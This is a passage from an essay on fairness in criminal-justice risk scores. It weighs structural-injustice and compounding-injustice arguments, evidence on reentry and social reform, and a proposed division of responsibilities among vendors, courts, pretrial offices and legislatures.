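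This approach can reduce the conflict between fairness measures, but it doesn't change the mathematics behind it, so it doesn't escape the conflict entirely, as Green says it does. Take the earlier example of a tool with a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the false positive rates are 40% and 17%. If better conditions closed half the gap in base rates by lowering the higher one to 40%, that group's false positive rate would fall to 27%, and the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 23 points to 10. However, the programmes tested so far would probably close only about one point of such a gap in base rates.

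Reducing the harm of a label can work much faster. In the earlier Broward example, each high-risk label meant ten extra days in jail. Cutting that to five would reduce the average gap between Black and White defendants with no new arrest from about two days to about one, without changing the scores or base rates.

Green applies the argument to data scientists in his 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism*, which he discussed in an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*. He contrasts his method, which judges an algorithm by its effects in the world, with the usual training in accuracy and fairness metrics. He traces the idea to a summer project for the city of Memphis, where his team built a model to predict which run-down properties needed investment. The city struggled to supply data on each property, and the team's website stopped working soon after the handover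 because the city didn't have the staff to maintain it. The biggest problem was that the city couldn't afford to repair or demolish the buildings the model picked out. A county that scores defendants for housing need but has no vacant flats has much the same problem.

Others start from the idea of structural injustice. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term for social processes that systematically threaten large groups with domination, or with losing the means to develop their abilities. Nobody has to intend the harm. One person may lose both a home and a job because a landlord checks criminal records, an employer moves to the suburbs and a council cuts a bus route, even though each may have an ordinary reason. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies this idea to algorithms. According to *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), she argues that even a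 fair distribution may matter little if nobody deals with the underlying power relations. A county could jail Black and White defendants at equal rates and still jail mostly people who can't pay rent.

Kasirzadeh also co-wrote *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026), which proposes measuring these conditions directly. It defines a social determinant as a feature of a place or institution that policy and investment have largely shaped. An area's school funding per pupil counts, but its postcode doesn't, because it can't be improved. The supply of cheap flats in a neighbourhood would also count, but a person's homelessness wouldn't, because that is a feature of the individual.

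Tang and colleagues argue that remedies based only on race can create new injustice. In their model of college admissions, minority applicants are concentrated in a poor region, and an applicant's preparation depends on region, not race. A race-based preference would then help minority applicants from the rich region, who had the same schooling as their neighbours, but not non-minority applicants from the poor region. A race-based cutoff in court could similarly help a Black defendant with a secure home and do nothing for a White defendant sleeping outdoors. But the model assumes that race makes no difference once region is fixed, and Pager's experiment with employers in Milwaukee showed that this isn't true of jobs. An audit that measured only differences between places would miss that discrimination.

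### Evidence that exists because of an injustice

A third group of writers thinks the wrong lies in using the evidence. The law professor Deborah Hellman argues for a duty not to compound an earlier injustice. Suppose a landlord illegally turns away a Black family, and the son moves in with a relative who charges no rent. If police later arrest him in Colorado, the 2013 version of the CPAT adds 9 points to his risk score because he pays nothing towards housing. If the court relies on that score, he suffers again for the landlord's wrong, even though the court didn't commit it.

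Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think Hellman's principle covers too much. They compare two ways for a city to decide where to send police. One uses records of past crime to predict where the next crimes will happen. The other uses cameras, spread evenly over the city, to find crimes in progress. Both send more officers to poor Black neighbourhoods, where segregation and lack of investment have led to more violent crime, so both compound an injustice in Hellman's sense. Yet most people find the cameras less troubling. They suggest this is because, in a just society, cameras would still show where crimes were happening, but records of past crime would be much less useful for deciding where to send police.

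Their test has four steps:

1. Find the mechanism that makes the evidence informative.
2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice.
4. Ask whether the evidence would still predict the outcome there.

When evidence fails the test, decision-makers should be more cautious about using it to punish people or take away their liberty, but they have an extra reason to use it to offer help.

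The test gives less definite answers for risk scores than Loi and colleagues suggest. They think COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would fail because the tools rely on things like past arrests, address and employment. The PSA uses neither address nor employment, so the case against it has to rest on criminal record. A record may predict arrest because police watch the same streets year after year, or because some people are more inclined to break the law wherever they live. Only the first link would weaken in a just society. Most records probably reflect some of each, and a yes-or-no test can't show how much.

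Homelessness raises a different problem for the test. Loi and colleagues say that diabetes passes as a predictor that a drug will work less well, even if poverty caused the diabetes, because the drug would work less well in any society. They say unstable housing fails as a predictor of poor treatment results, because a fairer society would help patients keep their appointments. But a fairer society would presumably still have a few people without an address, and a court's letters wouldn't reach them either. Whether homelessness passes therefore depends on whether the imagined society only has better housing or also has courts that find another way to contact people. Choosing between these requires a judgement about what courts owe defendants, which the test doesn't provide.

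Setting evidence aside can also harm people. If a score does identify people likely to commit violence, many of their victims will live in the same disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Loi and colleagues ask for caution rather than a ban, which leaves room for this concern, but they don't say how far a given risk of violence should override that caution.

### What the two camps really disagree about

Part of the dispute is about what the word "fair" should cover. Hedden says that when an algorithm has unjust results, the best response may be to change society, through reparations, criminal justice reform and changes to the tax code. Green wants much the same. Hedden would say that the prediction is fair and the society unjust, while Green would say that a fair process has to include the society. A legislature could accept either description and vote the same way on housing funds. Lawyers have a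 similar argument about rules that unintentionally burden one group more than another. Hedden notes that many legal systems call this indirect discrimination, while the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson thinks laws against it are better understood as a way of spreading opportunity.

The definition of "fair" still matters to a county choosing a tool because, as Green points out, officials treat a finding that an algorithm is "fair" as permission to use it. Under the narrow meaning, a calibrated score could count as fair even if using it sent homeless defendants to jail. Under the wide meaning, no tool in an unequal society could count as fair, so the verdict wouldn't help a county choose between a badly calibrated score and a well-calibrated one. Stating separately whether a score is accurate for each group and what its use leads to would avoid both problems.

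Even if everyone used the same words, they would still disagree on some questions, such as whether to make a score less accurate on purpose to offset an injustice elsewhere. Mayson opposes this because a distorted score hides where the problem is. Hedden prefers to use each tool only for its own purpose, and compares the question to a charge for driving in a crowded city. If the charge hurts poor drivers, he would keep it and cut their income tax, which addresses both traffic and inequality. He accepts that if the tax cut is politically impossible, a more complicated charge that spares poor drivers may be the next best option. That concession matters here because promised help often fails to arrive, as it has in federal prisons.

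The camps also disagree about what an accurate high score permits. Loi and colleagues think the origin of the evidence is itself a reason for caution before jailing someone. Long considers only how much good and harm detention does, so the origin would matter only if it changed those amounts. A judge following Long could detain a homeless defendant whom Loi and colleagues would release. Better social conditions would eventually make such cases rarer, but they don't settle what the judge should do today.

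### Practical objections

Neither courts nor the companies that sell risk scores can build housing. Hedden notes that a vendor can advise a court on how to use its product but usually can't require the court to follow that advice, and that a local government can choose a tool but can't rewrite national policy. These limits are a good reason not to blame a judge for a shortage of flats, but they don't excuse jailing someone for not having one. Courts also control some of the conditions that lead defendants to miss hearings or be arrested before trial. Mayson argues that hearing cases sooner would greatly reduce both, since there would be less time for either to happen.

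A federal court in Philadelphia runs a reentry programme for people at medium to high risk of violent reoffending. A judge regularly asks each participant how the court can help. Staff and volunteers help them find homes and jobs, and law students help them deal with old traffic fines and suspended licences. Over eleven years, 15% of participants had a new arrest or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people who didn't take part. The figures come from the judges' own report, and participants weren't randomly assigned, so much of the difference may come from who chose to take part. Mayson, who describes the programme, once volunteered there.

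**Changing social conditions takes years, and courts must decide cases in the meantime.** If a county scores 10,000 people a year and needs five years to build enough housing, it will have scored 50,000 people before the housing can help. Any such reform therefore needs an interim rule. Mayson proposes offering support to most people with high scores and restraining only those who pose an acute threat to an identifiable person. She argues that support is as promising as electronic monitoring, because there is little evidence about what reduces an individual's risk. On that argument, the main reason to prefer support is that it does less harm if it fails.

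A vendor can blame unequal base rates when its score mislabels people, but they don't excuse poor calibration, a secret formula or a badly chosen outcome. Those faults can be fixed without changing social conditions. When the federal prison score overpredicted reoffending among Black prisoners, for example, the Bureau of Prisons could have corrected it without providing more housing.

An agency can also adjust its scores until the figures look fair and use that as an excuse to leave everything else alone. McConvey and colleagues tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, simulating a college that buys its predictions and can't see or change the model. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide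 whether it was disadvantaged. The study isn't about courts, but a county that buys COMPAS also can't see the model's weights.

In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson finds that most limited criminal justice reforms have little lasting effect when researchers test them with the most reliable methods. She attributes this to strong forces that push people back towards the path they were already on. For example, someone may get nine weeks of paid work and then face the same record checks, rent and police patrols as before. She adds that small changes seldom set off large ones, and that a success in one place often doesn't carry over to another.

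Much of the evidence on reentry fits her account. The effect of the stimulus payments on parole violations mostly faded within a year, and the New York jobs programme had its effect in the first year. The clearest lasting effects came from large changes that continued for years, such as Denver's permanent rent subsidies and the loss of disability payments at 18. This is a serious reason to doubt that a short course or a one-off grant would close a racial gap.

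The evidence that large reforms would work is limited. Stevenson's finding covers programmes small enough for a trial, so it is of little use for judging reforms that change a whole city at once. Some research at that scale is encouraging. Mayson cites work by Patrick Sharkey and colleagues estimating that ten more community non-profits per 100,000 residents reduced a city's murder rate by 9% and its violent crime rate by 6%. But large reforms can also fail, and without a comparison group it may be impossible to tell. Governments can create comparison groups by starting a reform in some counties earlier than in others, or by using a cutoff date, as the 1996 welfare law did by accident.

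### What a combined policy would contain

No single body can do everything that Hedden, Green and Mayson ask for. The table sets out one way to divide the work.

| Who acts | What they would do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Company or agency that designs the score | Publish the items and their weights, and predict a specific outcome such as violent crime | Each year, outside researchers compare predicted and actual rates by race and housing status |
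| Court | Limit what a high score can lead to, keep it out of sentencing, and hear cases sooner | Compare jail rates by race and housing status before and after the change |
| Pretrial or probation office | Offer reminders, rides and housing referrals that people can refuse | Use a lottery where places are short, and compare missed hearings and arrests |
| Legislature | Fund housing and income support, remove bans that keep people with records from getting them, and set rules for buying scores | Start in some counties before others and compare them over several years |

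A court can immediately limit what a high score leads to, because that needs no new money or better forecast. Hearing cases sooner would need extra funding. The legislature's part will take longest, but only that part could change base rates much. Rules for buying scores also matter, because a county whose contract doesn't let it see the weights can't remove an item that adds too much to a score. If a score overpredicts for one group by more than a set margin, the rules could also require a court to stop using it for detention until the designer corrects it.

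Help with housing, work and food needs its own budget and staff. Mayson describes a policing strategy that promised social support to the people most likely to be involved in violence and threatened them with harsher punishment for even minor offences. In practice, the support tended to be neglected. Something similar could happen if one office had to both supervise defendants and find them homes, because supervision has deadlines and there may be no homes available.

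Even a well-funded programme has to decide who gets help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city where 5,000 Black and 5,000 White defendants have upcoming court dates and Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With $10,000 to spend, the plan that gets the most people to court produces 730 extra appearances but gives Black defendants only about 30% of the rides. Splitting the rides equally produces 710. When the researchers asked 144 Americans to choose, only 19% preferred the plan with the most appearances. The most common choice was to divide the rides in proportion to each group's share of the population. A data scientist can calculate that an equal split means 20 fewer appearances, but elected officials should decide in public whether to accept that.
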